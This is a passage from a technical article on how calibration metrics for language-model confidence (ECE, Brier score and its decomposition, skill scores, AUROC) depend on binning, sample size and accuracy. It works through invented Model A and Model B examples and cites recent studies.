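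In the familiar domain, Model B is underconfident by 5.7 points at 0.9 confidence and overconfident by 6.7 points at 0.5. With a separate bin for each value, its ECE is 0.06. With a single bin for both, the errors partly cancel. Mean confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.80, so ECE falls to 0.02. In the unfamiliar domain, Model B is overconfident at both values, so the errors don't cancel and ECE is 0.26 with one bin or two. The unfamiliar domain's ECE is therefore about four times the familiar domain's with separate bins, and 13 times with a single bin.

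In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured calibration error. For any set of bins, they construct a case in which the binned error is 0 but the true error is at least 0.49. In every bin, the model is far too confident on half the answers and not nearly confident enough on the other half, so the errors cancel. Binning also hides error in real models. For an image classifier tested on 25,000 pictures, 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

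### Why a perfectly calibrated model scores above zero

Using many narrow bins reduces cancellation but leaves fewer answers in each. Suppose a bin holds n answers, each with a probability p of being right, and the model's confidence in each is exactly p. The model is perfectly calibrated, but the share of right answers will rarely equal p. It varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). If n is not too small, this variation is close to a normal distribution, whose average distance from its centre is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. The expected gap is therefore

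$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so positive and negative gaps that arise by chance add up instead of cancelling. The table shows the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model whose answers are spread evenly across the bins and have about the same chance of being right in each. The smaller domain has 198 questions, as many as GPQA Diamond, a popular test of graduate-level science.

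| Questions | Accuracy | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.090 | 0.127 |
| 198 | 0.9 | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.076 |
| 2,841 | 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.033 |
| 2,841 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.020 |

Domain size and base accuracy both affect ECE. With ten bins, sampling noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 0.09 in a small, hard domain and 0.014 in a large, easy one. Halving this noise takes four times as many questions. The separate effect of accuracy described in the previous section remains however many questions there are.

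A wider spread of confidence reduces this noise a little. If the confidences run evenly from 0 to 1, many bins have an accuracy far from 0.5, where chance variation is smaller, and the expected ECE for 198 questions and ten bins is about 0.07. For the squared version of the metric, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) derives the exact expected value in this evenly spread case, which is close to B/(6N) for B bins and N answers. With ten bins, its square root is about 0.09 for 198 questions and 0.026 for the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, so noise explains very little of the large errors on that leaderboard.

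Noise also shrinks the measured difference between well-calibrated and poorly calibrated models. With ten bins, 198 questions and an accuracy near 0.5, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of 0.09, while a model that is overconfident by 10 points in every bin has an expected ECE of about 0.12. The true difference of 10 points shrinks to about 3 because every chance variation counts as error when the real gap is zero. When the real gap is large, chance rarely changes its sign, so positive and negative variations nearly average out.

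The number of bins has to balance cancellation against noise. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) calculates that once the bins are narrow enough to show the miscalibration, quadrupling their number halves the signal-to-noise ratio. The best number of bins depends on the number of answers and on how the errors vary with confidence, so no single number is right for every domain.

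When two scores are close, the number of bins can determine which looks better. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* also scores its signals on the same 842 questions. With 15 bins, stated confidence looks clearly better, with an ECE of 0.037 against 0.050 for the signal from the model's internals. With ten bins, the two are nearly equal, at 0.033 and 0.034. The models got 28% of these questions right. At that accuracy, noise alone could give a perfectly calibrated signal an ECE of up to about 0.04 with ten bins and 0.05 with 15, so neither signal is clearly miscalibrated.

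Larger differences in ECE remain when the bins change. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares the published confidence scores of a model called Laya with two adjusted versions. Going from five bins to 20 raises the ECE of the published scores from 0.133 to 0.156 and that of the better of the two adjusted versions from 0.065 to 0.090. However, the three sets of scores rank in the same order under all five binning rules.

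### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale into equal intervals, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. They are easy to interpret and can stay the same for every model and domain. But confident models put most of their answers in the top one or two bins, where overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out. The other bins each get only a handful of answers, so their estimates are noisy. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that a good model gives very few answers a confidence below 0.25 on a four-option test.

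To make equal-mass bins, researchers sort the answers by confidence and cut the list into groups of the same size, so the bin edges are close together where many answers have similar confidence. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) simulated image classifiers with known calibration error and found that equal-mass bins gave more accurate estimates than equal-width bins. But the edges of equal-mass bins depend on the data, which makes domains harder to compare. The top bin might run from 0.97 to 1 in trivia and from 0.85 to 1 in graduate physics.

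Equal-mass bins also don't correct for differences in domain size. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* sets the number of bins by the Sturges rule, which takes the base-2 logarithm of the number of answers, adds 1 and rounds up, with a minimum of five. Under this rule, a domain with 198 answers gets 9 bins of about 22 answers each, and a domain with 2,841 answers gets 13 bins of about 219 each. At an accuracy of 0.5, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an expected ECE of about 0.085 in the smaller domain and 0.027 in the larger one.

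### Confidence that clusters on round numbers

Models rarely use the whole scale when they give a confidence score. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) prompted six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on knowledge, mathematics and common-misconception questions. Each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its answers. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right on 85% of those answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of questions, and was right on 79% of those. If those answers had their own bin, they would add about 0.14 to the model's ECE, which was 0.15 in total.

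Most equal-width bins are then nearly or completely empty. An empty bin adds nothing to ECE, so a "ten-bin" ECE may be computed from only two or three bins. Having fewer occupied bins reduces the noise in ECE. With 198 questions and an accuracy near 0.5, a perfectly calibrated model that uses three values equally often has an expected ECE of 0.05, compared with 0.09 for one whose answers fill ten bins. Stated confidence therefore has an advantage over a smoother source, such as token probability, that is unrelated to calibration.

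Round numbers also tend to fall exactly on the edges of bins, and researchers treat edges differently. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) and *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) include a bin's upper edge but not its lower one, so 0.9 falls in the same bin as 0.85, and a confidence of exactly 0 falls in no bin. Kängsepp and colleagues include the lower edge instead and extend the last bin slightly to include 1.0, so 0.9 falls in the same bin as 1.0.

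Suppose a model gives 0.9 to 50 answers, of which 48 are right, and 1.0 to another 50, of which 45 are right. It is underconfident by 6 points at 0.9 and overconfident by 10 points at 1.0. If bins include their upper edge, the two values fall in different bins and ECE is 0.08. If bins include their lower edge, the values share a bin with a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.93, and ECE is 0.02. Computer arithmetic can cause the same problem, because a program may store an edge meant to be 0.3 as a number slightly above 0.3.

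Equal-mass binning can inflate ECE by splitting answers with the same confidence across bins. Model A gives 0.85 to all 100 answers in the familiar domain and is right on 85, so its ECE is 0 when they share one bin. If a program sorts these answers and cuts them into ten groups of ten, some groups will have seven right answers and others ten, and ECE will be about 0.09.

*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) shows how much the binning method can matter for recent models. With 15 equal-width bins, Claude Sonnet 5 had a median ECE of 0.075 across tasks, about half that of Jev (0.157), a model whose confidence values are almost continuous. With equal-mass bins, Sonnet 5's median rose to 0.156, while Jev's barely changed, at 0.154. Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 0.073 to 0.123. The paper describes the order of the models as stable, but equal-mass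 bins eliminated Sonnet 5's large lead over Jev. These figures alone aren't enough to tell whether equal-mass bins exposed errors that had been cancelling out or added noise by splitting identical confidence values across bins.

When a model uses few distinct confidence values, the simplest remedy is to give each common value its own bin and group the rare ones. This avoids cancellation and arbitrary splits. A separate bin for exactly 1.0 is especially useful because a perfectly calibrated model is never wrong at that confidence. Its bin would have no sampling noise, so any wrong answer there is real overconfidence unless the grader made a mistake.

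### Estimators that reduce the bias

Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction that comes from weather forecasting. It applies to the squared version of calibration error and subtracts from each bin an estimate of how much of the squared gap is due to chance:

$$\widehat{E}^2 = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left[(\mathrm{conf}_b - \mathrm{acc}_b)^2 - \frac{\mathrm{acc}_b(1-\mathrm{acc}_b)}{n_b - 1}\right]$$

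If the model outputs a single confidence value in each bin, the correction is right on average, so a perfectly calibrated model has an expected score of zero, though individual scores can be negative. The correction also reduces the number of answers needed for a good estimate, which then grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of in proportion to it. But errors that cancel inside a bin remain hidden, and the formula fails for a bin with one answer because n_b − 1 is zero. If every answer in a small bin is right, as often happens in easy domains, the formula subtracts nothing.

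Ordinary ECE has no such exact correction, because the absolute value makes the bias hard to calculate. Kumar and colleagues suggest estimating the bias by simulation. The researcher adds random noise to each bin's accuracy, measures how much ECE rises on average, and subtracts that rise from the original score. On two image datasets, this brought the estimates much closer to the truth. Some bias remains because the observed gaps already contain noise, and adding the same amount again raises ECE by less than the original noise did. For a perfectly calibrated model, the normal approximation implies that the method removes only about two-fifths of the false error, which would reduce an ECE of 0.09 to 0.05.

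Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins with a method they call the monotonic sweep. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time until accuracy falls from one bin to the next, then goes back to the previous number. The idea is that more confident answers should be right more often, so a fall probably means the bins have become small enough for noise to dominate. In simulations modeled on real image classifiers, the average size of the bias was about 30% smaller than with the debiased estimator, though the debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models.

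The sweep works less well when a language model gives right and wrong answers similar confidence. Accuracy may then fall from one bin to the next after only a few bins are tried, so the sweep stops with one or two bins and ECE is close to the overall gap between mean confidence and accuracy. In a domain where confidence better separates right from wrong answers, the sweep might use ten bins and detect errors that one or two would hide. Tied confidence values can also end the sweep early, because accuracy varies at random among groups with the same confidence.

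Kängsepp and colleagues describe calculating ECE as fitting a curve of accuracy against confidence, with a separate height for each bin, and measuring the curve's average distance from perfect calibration. Using too many bins overfits the curve to chance variation, while using too few makes it too crude. Overfitting raises the measured ECE because the same answers are used to fit the curve and measure the distance. One solution is to choose the number of bins by cross-validation, which fits the curve on some of the answers and checks how well it predicts the rest.

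Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, go further and do without bins in the final calculation. They divide the answers into five parts, fit a flexible curve to four of them and use it on the fifth, rotating until every part has had its turn. For each held-out answer, the curve only has to indicate whether accuracy at that confidence is above the confidence (s = 1) or below it (s = −1). The estimate is

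$$\text{V-ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i\,(z_i - c_i)$$

If the curve has the direction right, an answer's expected contribution is the true gap at that confidence. If it has the direction wrong, the contribution is minus that gap. A bad curve can therefore lower the expected score but never raise it above the true error. For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected score is zero whatever the curve looks like. (Berta and colleagues replace negative final scores with zero, which brings back a little upward bias.)

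They tested it on 176 two-class classifiers, using simulated labels so that the true error was known. V-ECE and its variants overestimated ordinary calibration error in 13% to 34% of trials, while most methods that fit and measure on the same answers did so in 69% to 98%. V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the true error. But its accuracy was statistically tied with that of plain ECE with 15 equal-mass bins, and methods that fit and measure on the same answers ranked the eight models on each dataset better, so V-ECE may add little for someone who wants to know which model is better calibrated. The classifiers used tabular data and had at least 915 test answers each. With a few hundred answers, the curve will get the direction wrong more often, so a small domain may look better calibrated than it is, whereas ordinary ECE tends to make it look worse.

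### Putting an interval on a difference

A single pair of ECEs doesn't show whether the difference between them could be due to chance. The usual way to find out is the bootstrap, which treats the test questions as a stand-in for all the questions the researcher might have used. A program randomly draws a new set of the same size from them, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of these differences form a 95% confidence interval.

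When two models have answered the same questions, the program should resample the questions and keep both models' answers to each one together. Yang and colleagues use this method, called a paired bootstrap, to check how stable their rankings are. An unusually hard question tends to hurt both models, so much of the random variation from the choice of questions cancels out in the difference between them. Resampling each model's answers separately would lose this cancellation and usually make the interval too wide. Both models should have the same bin edges, or at least the same rule for setting them.

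Different domains share no questions, so their questions can't be paired. The program resamples each domain separately, at its original size, and computes the difference between the two ECEs each time. The smaller domain usually accounts for most of the interval's width.

The bootstrap estimates how much the difference varies, but it doesn't remove the bias. Each resample adds noise to what is already in the data. For a perfectly calibrated model with 198 answers, ten bins and an accuracy near 0.5, the expected ECE is 0.09 in the original data and about 0.13 in the resamples, so the whole bootstrap interval may lie above the true value of zero. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, found in simulations that bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than they should, especially for models with little calibration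 error. The interval they derive avoids this problem, but it is for one model's squared calibration error, not for a difference between two ordinary ECEs.

In a paired comparison, the bias mostly cancels if the two models have similar accuracy and spread of confidence. It often doesn't cancel between domains. If one domain has 198 questions and the other 2,841, and accuracy is near 0.5 in both, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected difference in ECE of about 0.066. One remedy is to draw many random sets of 198 questions from the larger domain and average their ECEs, which equalises the effect of sample size but not of accuracy.

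A researcher can also estimate the noise in each domain's ECE directly, using a version of the consistency resampling described in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025). The researcher resamples the model's confidences and then generates random correctness labels, so that an answer with confidence 0.7 has a 70% chance of being marked right. The average ECE over many rounds is what a perfectly calibrated model with those confidences would get on a domain of that size. If the model's measured ECE is 0.08 and this average is 0.07, there is little evidence of miscalibration.

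When a domain has few questions, even a good estimator can reliably detect only large calibration errors. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a test for miscalibration with a 5% false-alarm rate. Detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 answers, and with fewer than 500, the test reliably detected only errors above 10 points. The Colombian law test has 305 questions across all its areas of law, so an ECE a few points higher in one area than in another would be almost no evidence of a difference in calibration.

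## The Brier score and its dependence on accuracy

The Brier score compares each confidence directly with its correctness label, so it needs no bins and avoids ECE's small-sample bias. But like ECE, it changes with accuracy. In the invented example, Model B scores better in the familiar domain, while Model A scores better in the unfamiliar one.

### Why the true probability gets the best score

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model gives it confidence q. The squared error is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected score is

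$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p. A model therefore gets its lowest expected score only by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

Absolute error resembles the Brier score but isn't a proper scoring rule. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) shows that its expected value is p + q(1 − 2p), where p is the probability that an answer is right and q is the stated confidence. This is linear in q, so the best confidence is always 0 or 1 unless p is exactly one half. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, a confidence of 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a confidence of 1 has only 0.30. The expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.30, so the Brier score favors reporting 0.7.

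A score can stop being strictly proper when someone rescales it. Kučinskas and colleagues introduced the Brier Index, which is 1 minus the square root of the Brier score, and at first described it as strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. A reader pointed out that for a single forecast the index is 1 minus the absolute error, which is not strictly proper. The Forecasting Research Institute, which had published the post introducing the index, agreed that the description was a mistake.

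ECE isn't proper either, since a forecaster who always predicts the base rate gets a perfect score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. The second forecast is more useful, but its ECE is about 0.01, while the first has an ECE of 0. The Brier score correctly ranks the second forecast higher, with 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first (lower is better).

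### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split the Brier score into three parts. His method groups answers that have the same confidence, so that group g has n_g answers, confidence c_g and accuracy a_g. The algebra above works with a_g in place of p, so the mean squared error in the group is (c_g − a_g)² + a_g(1 − a_g).

The average of a_g(1 − a_g) over the groups is the variation in correctness that remains within them. It equals the total variation, a(1 − a), minus the variation between groups. Substituting this gives

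$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}(c_g-a_g)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}(a_g-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is a squared calibration error, so despite its name, lower is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies lie from the overall accuracy, and higher is better. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (Delong and Wüthrich, 2026) describes both for a much wider class of scores, with reliability as the distance between a prediction and its calibrated version and resolution as the distance between a prediction and a constant. Uncertainty is the Brier score of the base-rate predictor. It is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and falls to zero at 0% and 100%.

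| Domain | Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A | 0 | 0 | 0.1275 | 0.1275 |
| Familiar | B | 0.0036 | 0.0576 | 0.16 | 0.106 |
| Unfamiliar | A | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.2325 |
| Unfamiliar | B | 0.0687 | 0.0267 | 0.24 | 0.282 |

In the familiar domain, Model B's resolution more than offsets its slightly worse reliability and higher uncertainty. In the unfamiliar domain, its resolution falls by more than half, and its reliability term is 0.046 worse than Model A's, compared with 0.004 in the familiar domain. These two changes reverse the ranking. The difference in uncertainty contributes almost nothing to the reversal because it is about 0.03 in both domains.

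Uncertainty matters much more in comparisons between domains. Model A's score rises by 0.105 from the familiar domain to the unfamiliar one, and uncertainty accounts for 0.0825 of that. Model B's score rises by 0.176, and uncertainty accounts for 0.08. Someone who saw only the Brier scores might blame all of each rise on worse confidence.

Recalibration would not restore Model B's lead. If both models matched their confidence to their accuracy in the unfamiliar domain, reliability would be zero, and Model A would score 0.21 and Model B 0.213. Model A's confidence would not help identify its wrong answers, but it would still score slightly better because more of its answers are right.

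When the outcome is whether a model's own answer is right, the uncertainty term depends on the model as well as the data. Models A and B face the same questions in each domain but have different uncertainty terms. Lane describes uncertainty as a property of the data, independent of the classifier. This holds in weather forecasting, where the forecast doesn't affect whether it rains.

Lane also warns that the decomposition is of little use when every confidence is different. Each group then contains one answer, so its accuracy is 0 or 1, and resolution equals uncertainty. These two terms cancel, so reliability equals the whole score. This is a problem for token probabilities but less so for stated confidence, which clusters on a few round numbers. Researchers can bin confidences that take many different values, but the three parts then no longer combine exactly to the Brier score, because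 confidence varies within each bin.

Small groups also distort the parts of the Brier score. If a perfectly calibrated model with an accuracy of 0.5 in every group spreads 198 answers evenly over ten confidence values close to 0.5, chance alone gives it an expected reliability of about 0.013 and a resolution of about 0.011. These errors and a tiny one in uncertainty offset each other in the total score, but they make the parts hard to compare between a small domain and a large one.

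### With fixed habits, the score is a straight line

Uncertainty is only part of the effect of accuracy, because a change in accuracy usually changes reliability and resolution too. Yang and colleagues work out the full effect under the same assumption as for ECE, that a model's confidence habits on right and on wrong answers stay fixed. Let L₁ be its mean squared error on right answers and L₀ its mean squared error on wrong answers. Then

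$$\mathrm{Brier}(a) = aL_1 + (1-a)L_0 = L_0 - a\,(L_0 - L_1)$$

This is a straight line in a. It slopes downward, meaning that higher accuracy gives a better score, whenever the model's errors are smaller on right answers than on wrong ones. Yang and colleagues expect most models to meet this condition, since they tend to give right answers higher confidence and are often overconfident on wrong ones. A very underconfident model can fail to meet it. For example, if a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.3, its score gets worse by 0.004 for each extra percentage point of accuracy.

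For Model B in the familiar domain, L₁ is 0.049 and L₀ is 0.334, so the line is 0.334 − 0.285a, which gives 0.220 at an accuracy of 0.40. The fall in accuracy alone would therefore have raised the model's score from 0.106 to 0.220. The score actually rose to 0.282, and the rest of the rise comes from confidence that separates right and wrong answers less well. The uncertainty term rose by only 0.08, which is less than the 0.114 rise due to accuracy.

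It may seem odd that a score containing the curve a(1 − a) can be a straight line. A model with one confidence value q shows how this works. Its resolution is zero and its reliability is (q − a)², so

$$(q-a)^2 + a(1-a) = q^2 + a(1-2q)$$

The a² terms cancel, leaving a line that touches the uncertainty curve at a = q, where the model is perfectly calibrated, and lies above it everywhere else. A model that always gives a confidence of 0.85 scores 0.4425 at 40% accuracy and 0.3025 at 60%. Uncertainty is the same at both accuracies, so the whole difference comes from reliability. The curve shows the score a model would get if its confidence always matched its accuracy instead of staying fixed at q.

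### The Brier skill score

The Brier skill score compares a model with the base-rate predictor:

$$\mathrm{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Brier}}{a(1-a)} = \frac{\text{resolution} - \text{reliability}}{\text{uncertainty}}$$

A perfect score is 1, the base-rate predictor scores 0, and a model scores below 0 if its calibration error exceeds its resolution. Model A goes from 0 in the familiar domain to −0.11 in the unfamiliar one, and Model B from 0.34 to −0.18. The ranking still flips, but unlike the raw scores, the negative scores also show that a user in the unfamiliar domain would do better to ignore either model's confidence and use its overall accuracy, if the user knew it. The base-rate predictor uses that accuracy, which is known only after the answers are graded, so a score slightly below zero isn't a bad result on unfamiliar questions.

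Unlike the raw score, the skill score has the same zero point in every domain. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* illustrates why this matters with a benchmark in which half the questions are coin flips and half are about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips gets a Brier score of 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but cuts the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.10, which looks better. Similarly, a raw average over several domains depends mostly on those where accuracy is near 50%.

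But the skill score still depends on accuracy. The table applies Model B's behavior in the familiar domain to other levels of accuracy.

| Base accuracy | Brier score | Uncertainty | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.277 | 0.160 | −0.73 |
| 0.40 | 0.220 | 0.240 | 0.08 |
| 0.60 | 0.163 | 0.240 | 0.32 |
| 0.80 | 0.106 | 0.160 | 0.34 |
| 0.90 | 0.078 | 0.090 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.063 | 0.048 | −0.33 |

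The Brier score improves all the way down the table, while the skill score rises and then falls. At 95% accuracy, answers with a confidence of 0.5 would be right 78% of the time, and this underconfidence lowers the model's skill score. A more accurate model can therefore have a better Brier score and a worse skill score than a weaker one, even on the same questions, because each model's skill score is measured against its own base rate.

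The skill score becomes unstable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%, because its denominator is close to zero. Suppose a model gives 0.94 to each of 100 answers. Its skill score is undefined if no answers are wrong, −0.25 if one is wrong, and −0.08 if two are wrong. The second mistake removes most of the apparent failure, so a skill score from a nearly solved benchmark depends on a handful of answers.

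Pooling the domains also raises Model B's skill score, from an average of 0.08 over the two domains to 0.19 on all 200 answers together. The pooled calculation compares the model with a predictor that assigns 0.60 to every answer, which is easier to beat than one that uses each domain's accuracy.

### Adjusting for the difficulty of the questions

Forecasting researchers have a related problem because forecasters often answer different questions. The choice of questions can affect their scores far more than skill does. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores on its main set of forecasts to the questions and 0.5% to the models, though the 0.5% is a rough estimate because it is based on only seven models.

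The simplest correction subtracts someone else's score on the same question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses the score of the median of the 11 previous forecasts by other people. *An IRT forecasting model* uses exam-design theory to estimate each forecaster's expertise and each event's difficulty together.

ForecastBench, a benchmark that asks language models and people about future events, adjusts each question's score by its estimated difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

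$$\mathrm{ABS}_i = \mathrm{BS}_i - \gamma_i + \bar\gamma$$

BS_i is the Brier score on question i, γ_i is the question's difficulty, and γ̄ is a reference average that keeps the result on a familiar scale. Suppose one forecaster scores 0.20 on questions with an average difficulty of 0.25, and another scores 0.12 on questions with an average difficulty of 0.10. If γ̄ is 0.175, the adjusted scores are 0.125 and 0.195, so the first forecaster now looks better.

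Adjusting a Brier score for question difficulty requires an estimate of that difficulty. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that ForecastBench uses the market's own Brier score for questions taken from prediction markets. For questions generated from data series, it fits a model that treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect. Because some forecasters answer the same questions, the model can also compare forecasters who answered different ones. According to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true skill in simulations by ForecastBench's makers, compared with 0.78 for a version of the skill score and 0.64 for the raw Brier score.

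These links can be weak. The superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, made their forecasts in July 2024 and shared no questions with GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the two are compared entirely through other models. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, makes the same objection in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By July 2026 the leading AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute cautions in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the extrapolation behind this result becomes less reliable with time.

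Subtraction can also correct too much. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score on a question was higher by 0.10, the average forecaster's was higher by only about 0.067. Subtracting the full 0.10 therefore makes forecasters look better on questions where the market scored poorly. The bias hardly affected the superforecasters' score, because their mix of questions happened to balance it out.

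Adjusting Brier scores for question difficulty only partly carries over to confidence in answers. It can help when two models have answered different questions from the same domain, for instance because one of them declined the hardest third. If they have answered the same questions, subtracting the same difficulty from both scores leaves the gap between them unchanged, including any part that comes from accuracy. Each model also predicts whether its own answer is correct, so the models don't share an outcome. A question's average Brier score across models therefore depends both on how hard the question is to answer and on how hard it is for a model to judge its own answer.

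Between domains, the adjustment measures how a model's score changes relative to other models' scores, which is probably not what a user wants to know. If difficulty is the average score of Models A and B, Model A goes from 0.011 worse than average in the familiar domain to 0.025 better than average in the unfamiliar one, so it appears to improve even though its own score got much worse. If every model were badly overconfident in physics, the adjustment would count that overconfidence as the difficulty of physics.

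### Two scales with one name

The Brier scores so far use only the confidence in the model's chosen answer and run from 0 to 1. Another version, closer to Brier's original, uses the probability of every option:

$$\mathrm{Brier}_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

Here p_ik is the probability that the model gives to option k on question i, and y_ik is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. This version ranges from 0 to 2. With two options it is twice the correctness version, but with more options no fixed factor converts one into the other. A uniform guess among four options scores 0.75 on the all-options version and 0.1875 on the correctness version. Lane notes that people now often divide the sum by the number of options, which returns the two-option score to a 0 to 1 scale but makes the worst possible four-option score 0.5.

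*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) reports all-options scores from 0.806 to 1.025 for two small open models. The highest score exceeds 1, the maximum on the correctness scale. All four results are worse than a uniform guess, which scores about 0.75, even though the models' accuracy was above chance. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, had an accuracy of 56% on the English questions and a mean confidence of 95%. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) divides score differences by 1 − 1/K, the score of a uniform guess over K options, to compare questions with different numbers of options.

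For open-ended questions, which have no list of options, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) scores one answer and its stated probability q, and treats every other answer as having probability zero. The penalty for a wrong answer is then q² for the misplaced confidence plus 1 for giving the correct answer no probability. The average penalty is the correctness version plus the error rate, so the two versions can rank models differently. In the familiar domain, Model B does better on the correctness version, but Model A has the lower average penalty once the error rate is added, 0.2775 to 0.306.

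Adding the error rate penalizes a model that deliberately answers every question wrongly and gives each answer zero confidence. On the correctness version, this model gets a perfect score of 0 because its confidence matches its accuracy, even though its answers are useless.

The paper then reverses the scale so that higher is better, which makes its score equal to accuracy minus the correctness version of the Brier score. After training on open-ended questions, a small model's accuracy rose from 19.3% to 22.4% and its score rose from −0.009 to 0.086. If accuracy and the score were averaged over the same answers, the correctness version fell from 0.202 to 0.138. For yes-or-no questions, the paper uses another scale, from −1 to 0, on which a constant forecast of 50% scores −0.25.

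## AUROC and measures that correct it for task difficulty

One can compute AUROC by counting pairs of one right answer and one wrong answer. In the familiar domain, Model B has 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, which makes 1,600 pairs. In 67 × 17 = 1,139 of them, the right answer has confidence 0.9 and the wrong one 0.5. In 13 × 3 = 39, the confidences are reversed. The remaining 422 pairs are ties and each count as half, so AUROC is (1,139 + 211) / 1,600 = 0.84.

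| Domain | Pairs | Right answer higher | Tie | Wrong answer higher | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1,600 | 1,139 | 422 | 39 | 0.84 |
| Unfamiliar | 2,400 | 1,056 | 1,088 | 256 | 0.67 |

Model B uses only two confidence values, so 26% of its pairs are ties in the familiar domain and 45% are ties in the unfamiliar one. Each tie pulls AUROC toward 0.5. Model A gives every answer the same confidence, so all its pairs are ties and its AUROC is exactly 0.5 in both domains.

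### Accuracy alone does not change AUROC

Let r(c) be the share of a model's right answers that get confidence c, and w(c) the same share for its wrong answers. The definition of AUROC then becomes

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \sum_{c}\sum_{c'} r(c)\,w(c')\left[\mathbf{1}(c>c') + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(c=c')\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. Accuracy does not appear in the formula. N answers with accuracy a form a(1 − a)N² pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so a change in accuracy changes the number of pairs, but the numbers of pairs scoring 1, ½ and 0 all change in the same proportion.

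Suppose Model B's accuracy fell to 0.40 but it still gave 0.9 confidence to the same shares of right and wrong answers as in the familiar domain. Its ECE and Brier score would get much worse, but its AUROC would stay at 0.84. The actual fall to 0.67 must therefore come from a change in how the model assigns confidence. In the unfamiliar domain, it gives 0.9 to only 60% of its right answers, down from 84%, and to 27% of its wrong answers, up from 15%.

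This makes AUROC look like the natural metric for comparing domains. The trouble is the condition that r and w stay fixed.

### Why the confidence distributions change with the domain

By Bayes' rule, a model that is calibrated in two domains with different accuracy cannot have the same distributions of confidence on right and wrong answers (r and w) in both. Its confidence has to shift between domains, which may change its AUROC. If a model doesn't adjust its confidence, so that r and w stay the same, its AUROC stays the same even though its accuracy differs.

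The mix of questions also affects AUROC. Suppose a model knows its exact chance of being right on every question and states it. Take two questions at random, with chances p and q, where p is the larger. The chance that the first answer is right and the second wrong is p(1 − q), the chance of the reverse is q(1 − p), and the difference between them is p − q. Averaging over all pairs of questions, and dividing by the chance that exactly one of the two answers is right, gives

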